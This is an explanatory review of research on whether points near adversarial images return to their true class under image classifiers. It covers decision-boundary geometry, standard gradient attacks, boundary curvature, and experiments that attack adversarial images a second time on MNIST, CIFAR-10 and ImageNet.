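# Whether Points Near an Adversarial Image Return to Its True Class

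## Adversarial images, decision boundaries and the data manifold

An adversarial image is a picture with a small alteration that makes an image classifier mislabel it, although the classifier labelled the original correctly and a person would give both versions the same label, called the true class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found an adversarial image close to every picture they tried.

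An attacker can change the pixels of a handwritten 8 a little at a time until a network that used to output 8 outputs 3. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, did this for every pair of digits, and almost all of the altered digits looked the same as the originals. If someone then changes the altered image again, by less than the attacker did, the network may still output 3, return to 8, or output another digit. Worzyk and Kramer (2018), in *Properties of adv−1*, attacked adversarial images a second time and found that many returned to their true class, which suggests that the region of wrong answers around such an image is thin. Whether it is thin depends on what "near" means, how the attacker made the image, and which nearby points are tested.

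### Pixel space and the classifier's regions

A network receives a grey-scale picture as a list of brightness values, one per pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. If each value is a coordinate, the picture is a point in a space with one dimension per value. Pictures in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, have 784 values. CIFAR-10 holds small colour pictures in ten classes, and each picture has three values per pixel, or 3,072 in total. ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception v3, a network used in several of the experiments, takes these photographs at 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 values in total.

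The two distances that matter most in this space are L2 and L∞. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every value. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. Of two altered images, one can be nearer to the original by L2 and the other nearer by L∞. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on both measures, while shifting every MNIST pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. The same shift across an ImageNet photograph gives an L2 distance of about 52. Carlini and Wagner did not argue for one measure as the best, and noted that none of them matches human judgement of similarity perfectly.

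The table shows the average length of the perturbation (the difference between the original and the altered image) that their own attacks needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class. They used a separate attack for each distance measure.

| Dataset | Values per image | Mean L2 length | Mean L∞ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 0.96 | 0.006 |

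The MNIST figure of 1.76 comes to about 0.063 per value when spread evenly over all the values. The ImageNet figure comes to about 0.002, less than half of one step on the 256-level scale for digital images. A radius that is very small on MNIST would therefore be very large on ImageNet.

The classifier computes a score, called a logit, for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. This divides pixel space into decision regions, one for each label, as *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes. A region may consist of several disconnected pieces. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores tie and the label changes.

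An adversarial image lies across a decision boundary from its original. Its distance from the original can be much larger than its depth, which is the distance to the nearest decision boundary in any direction. For example, the altered 8 could lie at a distance of 2 from the original and have a depth of 0.02.

### Where an attack stops

Most attacks in this literature use the gradient of the network's loss. The loss grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and the gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The attacks differ in when they stop, which matters for the points near the resulting image.

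Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, J the loss and ε the budget. The formula moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, without checking where the decision boundary is. On MNIST, the usual ε of 0.25 allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 7, about four times the average in the table. One network in the paper mislabelled 89.4% of such images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

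The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step with a small step size and clips the result each time so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each pixel by one brightness level per step. For a budget of 16 levels, they took 20 steps so that the image could reach the edge of the allowed range. The method keeps raising the loss after the label changes, so the image can move well into the wrong region.

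Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, but it starts from random points inside the allowed range. The experiments in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used up to 100,000 random starts for a single image and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. PGD has become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

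*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead looks for the shortest way out of the current region. For a two-class linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is a plane, the distance to it is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, and the shortest path is perpendicular to it. A deep network is not linear, so DeepFool takes a linear approximation of it at the current point, steps to the approximation's boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. Because the procedure tends to end on the boundary itself, DeepFool lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM at the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of the images.

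The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), in its L2 version, searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(highest rival logit − target logit, −κ)

and adjusts the constant c by repeated bisection. With κ set to 0, the second term stops falling as soon as the target class (3, in the example) draws level with its closest rival, and from then on only a shorter perturbation can lower the total. The search therefore ends at the boundary. A larger κ requires the target to lead by that margin, which generally puts the image deeper.

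The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), is designed to change few pixels, though it may change each one a lot. It scores pixels by how much changing them raises the target class and lowers the others, alters the highest-scoring pair, and repeats until the label changes or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. Carlini and Wagner could not run it on ImageNet because the search over pairs of pixels is too large.

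DeepFool and CW with κ = 0 are minimal attacks. They search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and stop just past the boundary. FGSM, BIM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks. JSMA fits neither category well. It stops at its first success, but it sets pixels to full black or full white, so its last step can cover an L2 distance of up to 1.4. The image may therefore end up some distance beyond the boundary.

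Images made with the same attack, such as FGSM, can be close to the decision boundary in one study and far past it in another, depending on how the attack was run. Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM and BIM as searches for the smallest ε that worked. Worzyk and Kramer did the same with FGSM but left BIM at its standard settings.

CW and JSMA as described are targeted attacks, meaning they aim for one chosen wrong class. DeepFool is untargeted, as are FGSM, BIM and PGD in the forms given above, so any wrong class counts as success. All six need the network's gradients, unlike the Boundary Attack, for example, which uses only output labels.

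### What it means for the true class to be near

The network labels the original image of the 8 correctly, and the distance from that image to the altered one is the length of the perturbation. So for any network and attack, every adversarial image has a point of its true class within that distance. A claim that the true class is "nearby" is therefore informative only if it specifies how near.

A minimal untargeted attack moves an image just outside its true-class region, so a short step back returns it to the true class. With a targeted attack, a short step back may lead to a third class instead. An image moved from 8 to 3, for example, can pass through the region for 5 on the way, and a short step back would then lead to 5.

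Four things remain open once the trivial part is out of the way:

1. How near is the closest true-class point, compared with the original?
2. What share of the points at a given distance have the true class?
3. Can someone who does not have the original find such a point?
4. Does any of this survive an attacker who knows about it?

Finding one point of the true class near an adversarial image does not show that most nearby points belong to that class. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small MNIST network and found that adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it mislabel every image in the training set, while larger random noise, averaging 0.1 per pixel, made it mislabel none. Every natural image had wrong-class points close by, but random sampling almost never hit them. Similarly, an adversarial image of an 8 that the network labels 3 could have a point labelled 8 very close by,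 even if almost every randomly chosen neighbour is labelled 3. The results for natural images do not establish whether this happens around adversarial ones.

This is why any mention of a "true-class neighbourhood", meaning the points near an adversarial image that the classifier assigns to the true class, should state the distance, the share of nearby points that qualify, and the search method.

The third item matters because anyone trying to repair an altered image has only that image and cannot use the original as a guide. They can add random noise or run a second attack, which tries to change the adversarial image's label again. The return rate is the share of adversarial images whose label becomes the true class after such a treatment. It is a stricter measure than the share whose label changes, because a label can change from one wrong class to another.

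A defence that stops existing attacks can fail against an attacker who knows about it, as happened with defensive distillation. This training method had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that those attacks were failing for technical reasons, such as gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and rewrote the objective that their attack minimises. It then succeeded on every image. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence or test it will face is called an adaptive attack. If a method of recovering the true class relies on adversarial images lying just past the decision boundary, an adaptive attacker can push them further past it.

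### The true class and the data manifold

Almost every point in pixel space looks like static. The pictures that a camera or a pen could produce make up a tiny part of it, and researchers usually think of that part as a data manifold, a thin, curved sheet with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes it as a lower-dimensional object embedded in the space of all pixel values. Nobody has an exact description of the sheet for a real dataset. One common explanation of adversarial images, repeated in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), is that attacks push pictures off the sheet.

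A common sketch shows two clusters of dots on a plane with a line between them, and an adversarial image is a dot that has crossed the line towards the other cluster. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) calls that sketch highly misleading and replaces it with a two-dimensional sheet of training points inside a three-dimensional space. The third dimension lets a point cross the boundary by leaving the sheet, so an altered 8 can be classified as a 3 without having moved towards any real 3.

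Whether a classifier assigns the true class to points near an adversarial image is a separate question from whether that image, or the point it returns to, is close to natural images. The classes of nearby points depend on which network was trained, but closeness to natural images depends only on the data.

Whether an image is near the data manifold is a separate question from which side of a decision boundary it is on. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to an MNIST network, and it assigned more than 50% probability to a single digit for 98.35% of them, even though such images are far from the manifold. The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked classified only 80% of ordinary test pictures correctly, so one in five of these natural pictures was on the manifold but on the wrong side of a boundary.

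Suppose a second attack turns the false 3 back into an 8. The new point is in the region for 8, but it may be no closer to natural handwriting than before, and it could be further away because the second attack adds another perturbation. Since the original image lies on the manifold, the adversarial image cannot be further from the manifold than the length of its perturbation. Anything more precise requires building an approximation of the manifold and measuring distances to it.

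### Pockets or broad regions

The first papers on adversarial images disagreed about what surrounds them. Szegedy and colleagues described low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture would rarely find. They suggested that the set of adversarial images may be extremely rare but dense, like the rational numbers, so that one lies close to virtually every test picture, but said they did not deeply understand how often such images occur.

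*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) develops the analogy with a classifier that correctly separates positive from negative numbers, except that it misclassifies every rational number. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number in the test. The paper then raises the question of what mechanism would make a network behave so strangely, which the analogy does not explain.

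If it were literally true, nearly every point near a misclassified image would be classified correctly, and even a tiny random perturbation would almost always change the label from 3 back to 8.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial images fill broad, continuous regions rather than pockets. Their argument starts from a linear score w·x with n weights of average size m. A perturbation that moves each input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. With 784 pixels and an ε of 0.1, that is about 78 times m. If the signs of the perturbation are random instead, and the weights are all about the same size, most of the changes cancel and the score moves by only about 3 times m. On this account, the effect depends mostly on the perturbation's direction, and any step that is long enough and points roughly the right way will succeed.

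To demonstrate this, they moved a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction by varying ε and tracked the scores of all ten digits. The network gave the correct label only in a band around the original image, and beyond it the wrong labels were stable over wide ranges of ε. They also argued that errors at very precise locations could not explain why different networks mislabel the same images, often in the same way.

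Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial images lie in isolated pockets, but their paper also contains evidence against this view. They took adversarial images with an average change of 0.06 per pixel and increased the change to 0.1 in the same direction. The networks under attack still mislabelled every image. For one set of these images, the error of a second network, with different layer sizes and the same training data, rose from 26.2% to 98%. Isolated pockets would not produce these results. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) also describes the pockets view as undermined by later work, which found dense regions where the view predicted isolated points.

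The evidence for wrong-class regions is stronger than the evidence for the linear mechanism meant to explain them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to the next along a line. An image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper presents this as falsifying the assumption behind the linear account. But Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from original to adversarial images and found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly. Both results can be right, since a line made of many short segments may still look nearly straight. A wrong-class region can also be continuous whether or not the network is linear inside it.

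The correctly labelled region around a natural digit is thin in the direction an attack takes and very wide in most others. In the MNIST tests of 2013, noise averaging 1 per pixel left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. This noise has an L2 length of roughly 28, against about 2 for the adversarial changes in the same tests. Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded from their plot that correct labels occur only on a thin manifold around the data, which is too strong a claim about all directions.

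The evidence against pockets has the same limitation, because it too follows the attack's own direction outwards. It shows that the wrong-class region continues for some distance past the point where the attack stopped, but gives little information about the region's width. A region can be long in one direction and still be narrow. Depending on how the boundary bends, the altered 8 might be in the middle of a wide region classified as 3, or in a thin one with 8s on both sides.

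## What geometry predicts about points near a decision boundary

Nobody can directly inspect a decision boundary in 3,072 dimensions, but for a few simple boundary shapes, a little arithmetic gives the share of nearby points that have the true class.

### A flat boundary

Suppose the boundary between 3 and 8 is flat near the altered image, which lies a distance d inside the region classified as 3. A step of length d straight back brings the image to the boundary, and a slightly longer step returns it to 8.

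Random noise does much worse. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. Only the part perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across, and that part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. A noisy copy therefore crosses with probability

Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The probability is 31% at d = 0.5σ and 2.3% at d = 2σ. Stronger noise raises it towards one half but never to one half. A repair method that takes the most common label among many noisy copies would therefore output 3 at every noise level. If most noisy copies of an adversarial image do return to the true class, either the boundary bends or the wrong-class region is thin enough for noise to pass through it.

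The same formula applies to a natural image on the other side of the boundary, so it can be used to test whether the boundary is flat. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the error rate under noise to predict the distance to the nearest error. With σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% implies a distance of about 0.23. For most test images in the paper, the distance was close to what a flat boundary predicts.

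### Noise compared with the shortest perturbation

In n dimensions, Gaussian noise has an L2 length of about σ√n, but only about σ of that lies along the direction to the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) turns this into a theorem by comparing the shortest perturbation that changes the label with the shortest one that does so within a random m-dimensional subspace. When m = 1, the subspace is a single random line through the image, which is the paper's model of pure noise.

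For a flat boundary, the perturbation in the subspace is longer by a factor of about √(n/m), with high probability. The estimate is tight for m of 250 or more. It is much looser for m = 1, because a single random line may run almost parallel to the boundary. The typical factor for one line is on the order of √n, or about 55 for CIFAR-10.

The result extends to curved boundaries that satisfy

κ · r ≤ 0.2 · m / (ζ · n)

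Here r is the distance to the boundary, and ζ is at least 1 and depends on m and the required confidence. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against either side of the boundary where it bends most sharply. For a single random line on CIFAR-10, the condition requires this radius to be more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary, even with ζ = 1.

The theorem does not require the starting point to be a natural image. For an adversarial image, r is its depth past the boundary. If a CIFAR-10 image is 0.02 past a flat boundary, a search in both directions along a random line would typically have to go about 1.1 to leave the wrong class. In a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the shortest distance out would be about 0.2.

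Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(n/m) estimate around natural images, using one network on MNIST, one on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. The measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction for subspaces ranging from the full space down to 1% of the dimensions. They did not test the estimate along random lines, but they showed one example, a photograph of a cauliflower on which the noise needed to change the label was clearly visible.

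They also did not measure κ, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Instead, they drew two-dimensional slices and saw little bending, except where the boundaries of two classes met. In some of these slices, the curvature was small enough to meet the theorem's condition for subspaces with 0.1% of the dimensions. Real networks therefore behave as the theorem predicts for subspaces of moderate size, but it is unknown whether they meet its curvature condition for pure noise.

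### How close the boundary comes to an image

The theorem gives a ratio between two distances but not the size of either. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a result about the distance itself for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier that applies the same small filters at every position.

Their theorem concerns a two-class network with random weights and an input whose values are all between −1 and 1. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the label, and the step's length is bounded by a constant that does not depend on the number of pixels, n. If most values are well away from zero, this length is of the order of ‖x‖/√n, where ‖x‖ is the L2 length of the image. That is roughly the size of one typical pixel value. A perturbation shorter by more than a constant factor would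 generally not change the label.

A slightly simplified version of the proof follows the gradient continuously instead of taking one step. It relies on three facts that hold with high probability:

- The network's output is no larger than some constant a, and its sign gives the label.
- The gradient at the image has a length of at least C.
- The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C.

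Moving a distance of 2a/C against the output therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output's sign flips.

If the boundary is flat enough, multiplying this distance by the √n factor for noise gives a noise length similar to the length of the image itself. This is consistent with the heavy noise the MNIST network tolerated in the 2013 tests.

The theorem's main assumption is that the weights are random, which is no longer true once a classifier is trained. The theorem also requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the widely used ReLU. Even so, the average CW perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are about as short as the theorem would suggest. The theorem does not cover second attacks, because it requires the input to be chosen before the weights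 are drawn, and an adversarial image depends on the weights.

### How much of the surrounding space is adversarial

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, asked how much of the space around a natural image belongs to the wrong class. They proved that if a flat boundary is at distance ε and points are drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around the image, the share of points across the boundary is at most

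½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

On CIFAR-10, with a ball five times as wide as ε, this comes to about 3 in 10²⁸.

The ball in this theorem is centred on the natural image, so the theorem does not show that nearly every point near an adversarial image has the true class. DeepFool's extra 2% puts the adversarial image about 0.02ε past the decision boundary. In a ball centred on the adversarial image with the same radius of 5ε, about 41% of points have the true class and 59% the wrong one. The wrong class is almost absent from the ball around the natural image, even though the two centres are close together compared with the width of the ball.

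Sutton and colleagues also concluded that adding random noise to an attacked image is very unlikely to produce a correct label. In their flat-boundary model, this is true for an image as far past the boundary as the original was in front of it, but not for one that has only just crossed.

One of their theorems shows why. It concerns two classes that fill the halves of a ball and touch along the flat face. In high dimensions, most of the data is very close to the boundary, and the chance that noise changes a label does not shrink to zero as the dimension grows. A minimal attack similarly leaves an image close to a decision boundary.

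Their other results cover whole datasets and need further assumptions. In the simpler version, the points in each class are drawn from a ball, with a density that never exceeds a fixed multiple of the uniform density on that ball. The boundary is flat and passes midway between the centres of the balls. The classifier then has high accuracy and a very low error rate under random noise, even though almost every data point has an adversarial image nearby. The error rate under noise shrinks exponentially with the dimension. If natural images lie on a thin data manifold, they do not meet the density assumption, because the manifold has no volume in pixel space and the density there has no upper limit.

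A more general version drops this assumption and allows an uneven boundary, as long as its slope relative to some flat plane never exceeds a limit L. The exponentially small term remains only if L is below 1 (a slope of less than 45 degrees) and most of the data is far enough from the boundary. The experiments tested the theory's predictions about noise but did not measure L.

For these experiments, they trained small networks to separate pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (28 by 28 pictures of clothing) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and used two pretrained networks for ImageNet. They moved each image along its gradient until the label changed and recorded the length of that perturbation. Then they added 2,000 random perturbations, drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that length.

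The table gives the share of attackable test images that the network mislabelled after at least one of the 2,000 perturbations. The first three rows are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Dataset | Radius 2× attack | Radius 5× attack | Radius 10× attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
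| ImageNet, VGG19 | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

Most images kept their label through all 2,000 attempts at five times the attack's length.

The error rates do not match what a flat boundary at exactly the recorded distance would produce. On CIFAR-10, such a boundary would give almost no errors at a radius of ten times the attack's length, but the networks mislabelled about 41% of the images at least once. The attack explains part of this gap, since it tried only one direction and may have missed a shorter way across. If the true distance were about 0.6 times the recorded one, a flat boundary would produce roughly the observed rate. On Fashion-MNIST, a flat boundary would give at least one error for nearly every image at the same radius, but the networks made one for only 57%. A boundary that bends away from the natural image would have this effect.

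As in the 2013 tests, all of these perturbations started from natural images, so they leave open what surrounds the altered 8.

### A curved boundary

Now suppose that the region labelled 3 is a ball of radius R and the altered 8 is inside it at depth d. In high dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. On CIFAR-10, typically only about 1.8% of its length lies along the line from the centre of the ball through the image. Noise of length ℓ therefore moves the image almost sideways, and by Pythagoras its new distance from the centre is about

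√((R − d)² + ℓ²)

A noisy copy of the image typically leaves the ball when the noise length ℓ exceeds √(2Rd − d²). With R = 10 and d = 0.1, this threshold is 1.41, or about 0.025 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, and about half the copies leave at that length. At a length of 2, about 99.7% leave the ball, whereas 0.3% would cross a flat boundary at the same depth.

This ball's radius is only 100 times the depth, so it is far too curved for the 2016 theorem to apply. With such a ball, most noisy copies can leave the wrong class, which is impossible with a flat boundary. But copies that leave the region for 3 may not enter the region for 8, because other classes may also border the ball. If the region for 8 is round instead, and the altered image is just outside it, noise moves nearly all the copies further from that region.

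Real boundaries bend by different amounts in different directions. The principal curvatures describe this bending along a set of perpendicular directions, and their average, κ̄, determines how the bending affects noisy copies. We take κ̄ to be positive where the boundary curls around the adversarial image. For moderate bending, noise of length ℓ effectively brings the boundary closer by about ½ℓ²κ̄, and most copies cross once this exceeds d.

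Slight bending of the boundary can therefore greatly affect an adversarial image while barely affecting the original. Suppose the original is at distance 1 from the boundary, the adversarial image is 0.02 past it, and the bending shifts the boundary by 0.05. That shift changes the original's distance by 5%, which would hardly show in a test of flatness, but it is enough to send most noisy copies of the adversarial image across the boundary.

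Measurements suggest that the average bend is in the direction that favours return. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, computed the principal curvatures of two CIFAR-10 networks at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 natural images. Most were close to zero. The rest included both signs, but on average the boundary bent away from the natural image and so curled around the adversarial one. (One table in the paper gives the signs the other way round, but the text and the detection algorithm agree with each other.)

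They then used the difference to recover the true class of DeepFool images on ImageNet. For each alternative class, they estimated the average curvature of the boundary with that class, then picked the class with the highest value. This was the true class for 92% of the images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19, so the curvature near a minimal adversarial image can help identify its original class. On GoogLeNet, the method detected altered images less well when they multiplied the perturbations by 2 or 5, as one would expect if the signal exists only near the boundary.

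Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, also found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they measured on CIFAR-10. On average, the boundary tended to bend away from natural images. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial images as well as ordinary ones, made the boundary flatter. By the formula above, curvature should then do less to help noise return an image to its true class.

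They also searched for the boundary in 50 mutually perpendicular directions around each of 100 test images. In the ordinary network, a perturbation of L2 length 0.5 was enough to cause an error along each of the first ten directions, for every image. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly from one direction to the next, which they take as evidence against isolated adversarial points. Many directions therefore lead from an image to a wrong class, although the search covered only 50 of 3,072 dimensions.

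These curvature measurements have a technical weakness when the network uses ReLU activations. Such a network is made of linear pieces, so its decision boundary is flat except at the joins, where curvature is undefined. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) explains that the published values for these networks come from differences between nearby points, which in effect replace the boundary with a smooth approximation. Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem by using a smooth activation function, which had little effect on accuracy.

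Theory alone does not settle how curved the boundary should be. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) shows that boundaries can become exponentially more curved as layers are added, whereas the measurements found them nearly flat in most directions. The paper analyzes networks with random weights, so its result may not apply to trained ones.

### A third class nearby

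With more than two classes, a second attack can leave the wrong class and still miss the true one. If the scores are roughly linear near the image, the distance to the boundary with class k is

(current class's score − score of k) / ‖difference between their gradients‖

The formula is exact for a linear classifier. The smallest second perturbation leads to whichever class has the smallest distance.

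Suppose the network labels the altered 8 as a 3, and that 5 is the other nearby class:

| Class | Score gap to 3 | Length of gradient difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (true class) | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 5 (third class) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

The second attack turns the image into a 5. But the class with the second-highest score is not always the nearest. If the gradient difference for 5 had a length of 1, its distance would be 0.5, and the image would return to 8 even though 5 still scored higher.

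After a minimal untargeted attack, the gap to 8 is close to zero. With the same gradient difference, a gap of 0.01 puts the boundary 0.005 away, and the image returns to 8 unless the boundary with a third class passes very near the same point. After a targeted attack, neither the small gap to 8 nor the return to 8 is guaranteed.

BIM and PGD keep lowering the probability of 8 after the label has changed. As the attack continues, the gap to 8 tends to widen but the gap to 5 may not, so a third class becomes more likely to be the nearest.

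## Attacking an adversarial image a second time

Worzyk and Kramer measured how often adversarial images return to their true class after a second, standard attack. This attack treats the network's label for the adversarial image as correct, so it does not need the original image or its label. If the network labels the altered 8 as a 3, the attack changes the image to make the network output something other than 3.

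If the geometry above is roughly right, a second attack should usually return images from minimal attacks to their true class after a short step, but it should often move images from fixed-budget attacks into a third class.

### Two rounds of attacks

In the first round, Worzyk and Kramer tried to make 1,000 adversarial images with each attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST (98.82% accuracy), a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 (91.62%) and a pretrained Inception v3 on ImageNet (78%). An altered image counted as adversarial if the network had labelled the original correctly but gave the altered version any wrong label. On ImageNet they started from only 1,000 photographs. If the network labelled 78% of those correctly, at most about 780 could qualify, so the ImageNet rates are probably based on fewer images than the others.

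They used five attacks from the CleverHans software library: FGSM, BIM, CW, JSMA and the virtual adversarial method (VATM), which moves an image a set distance in the direction that most changes the network's output probabilities. For FGSM, they raised ε gradually until the label changed. They ran the other attacks at the library's standard settings, except that they limited JSMA on CIFAR-10 to altering 10% of the pixels, because it never finished without a cap. JSMA needed too much computation for ImageNet, so they used only the other four attacks there.

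In the second round, they ran every attack on every adversarial image with the same networks and settings. This gave 25 pairs of attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 16 on ImageNet. For each pair, they recorded the L2 length of the second perturbation and the share of images that returned to their true class.

### Which images returned

The table gives the return rates on MNIST. Each column is for the attack that made the adversarial images, and each row is for the attack that altered them again.

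| Second attack | CW images | FGSM images | JSMA images | VATM images | BIM images | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.6% | 97.4% | 74.2% | 68.9% | 22.1% | 72.4% |
| BIM | 99.5% | 91.9% | 79.3% | 63.7% | 20.5% | 71.0% |
| CW | 99.6% | 96.7% | 70.8% | 65.5% | 19.5% | 70.4% |
| VATM | 54.3% | 48.1% | 44.6% | 36.8% | 5.0% | 37.8% |
| JSMA | 10.9% | 9.9% | 12.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.8% |

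When the second attack is FGSM, BIM or CW, the return rate depends mostly on which attack made the adversarial image. Switching between these three second attacks changes the rate by less than 9 percentage points in any column, while changing the first attack from BIM to CW raises it from about 20% to nearly 100%.

The return rates in the columns follow roughly the order that depth would predict. Nearly all the images from CW and the adjusted FGSM return, compared with about three quarters from JSMA, which can overshoot, and about a fifth from BIM, which has a fixed budget. Worzyk and Kramer thought it especially interesting that CW images return so often even though CW makes the shortest perturbations, but short perturbations and frequent returns go together in a minimal attack.

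JSMA is the exception among the second attacks, with a return rate between 9.9% and 12% whatever the first attack was. Steering each image to a random digit other than its current label would hit the true class one time in nine, or 11.1% of the time. JSMA steers towards a chosen class, and picking that class without regard to the true one would explain all of these rates. Its low return rate therefore gives little information about what surrounds the images.

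Worzyk and Kramer counted how many second attacks changed the label at all but did not publish those counts, so a BIM image that did not return to its true class may have moved to a third class or kept its wrong label. On MNIST, a move to a third class is more likely, at least when the second attack is CW, because CW rarely fails to change a label.

The next table compares the three datasets. The last two rows are averages over all the second attacks, including the weak ones.

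| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, FGSM second | 72.4% | 50.5% | 39.8% |
| CW images, FGSM second | 99.6% | 97.5% | 90% |
| CW images, CW second | 99.6% | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| CW images, all second attacks | 72.8% | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| BIM images, all second attacks | 15.5% | 0.26% | 0.91% |

The average return rate under FGSM falls by almost half from MNIST to ImageNet, but CW images account for little of that drop. Without them, the average is about 66% on MNIST, 39% on CIFAR-10 and 23% on ImageNet. The CW average is higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 partly because the CIFAR-10 average includes a low JSMA row and the ImageNet average has no JSMA row.

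The attack settings probably explain much of the fall. BIM ran with the same standard budget on all three datasets, but by Carlini and Wagner's averages, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images need far smaller perturbations than MNIST images. A budget that moves an MNIST image moderately far past the boundary would move a CIFAR-10 image many times further than necessary.

Something similar may have happened with FGSM. The search for the smallest ε can overshoot by up to one increment. An increment of 0.001 in every value is an L2 distance of 0.03 on MNIST but 0.52 on ImageNet. Worzyk and Kramer did not report their increments, so the size of this effect is unknown.

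The BIM result in particular seems to depend on the settings. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, found return rates of 99.1% to 100% for BIM images on the same three datasets, using a different library's default settings.

### The length of the second perturbation

Worzyk and Kramer also found that the second perturbation is usually shorter than the first. For each attack, they compared the L2 lengths of its perturbations on natural images with those on adversarial images. An adversarial image near a boundary should need a shorter perturbation than a natural image, so the length could indicate whether someone has already attacked the image.

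They computed a 99% confidence interval for each average length and checked whether the intervals overlapped. On MNIST, with CW, FGSM or JSMA as the second attack, the average was clearly lower for adversarial images, except those made with BIM. On CIFAR-10, CW and JSMA gave a clear difference for four of the five kinds of adversarial image, and FGSM did for all five. On ImageNet, CW and FGSM gave a clear difference for three of the four kinds.

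The CIFAR-10 result for BIM images shows that a short second perturbation does not always lead to the true class. Under FGSM, the second perturbations of these images were clearly shorter on average than those of natural images. But at most 1.3% of the BIM images returned to their true class under FGSM, since the return rate averaged 0.26% over five second attacks. The images were evidently near a boundary, but the true class was almost never on the other side of it.

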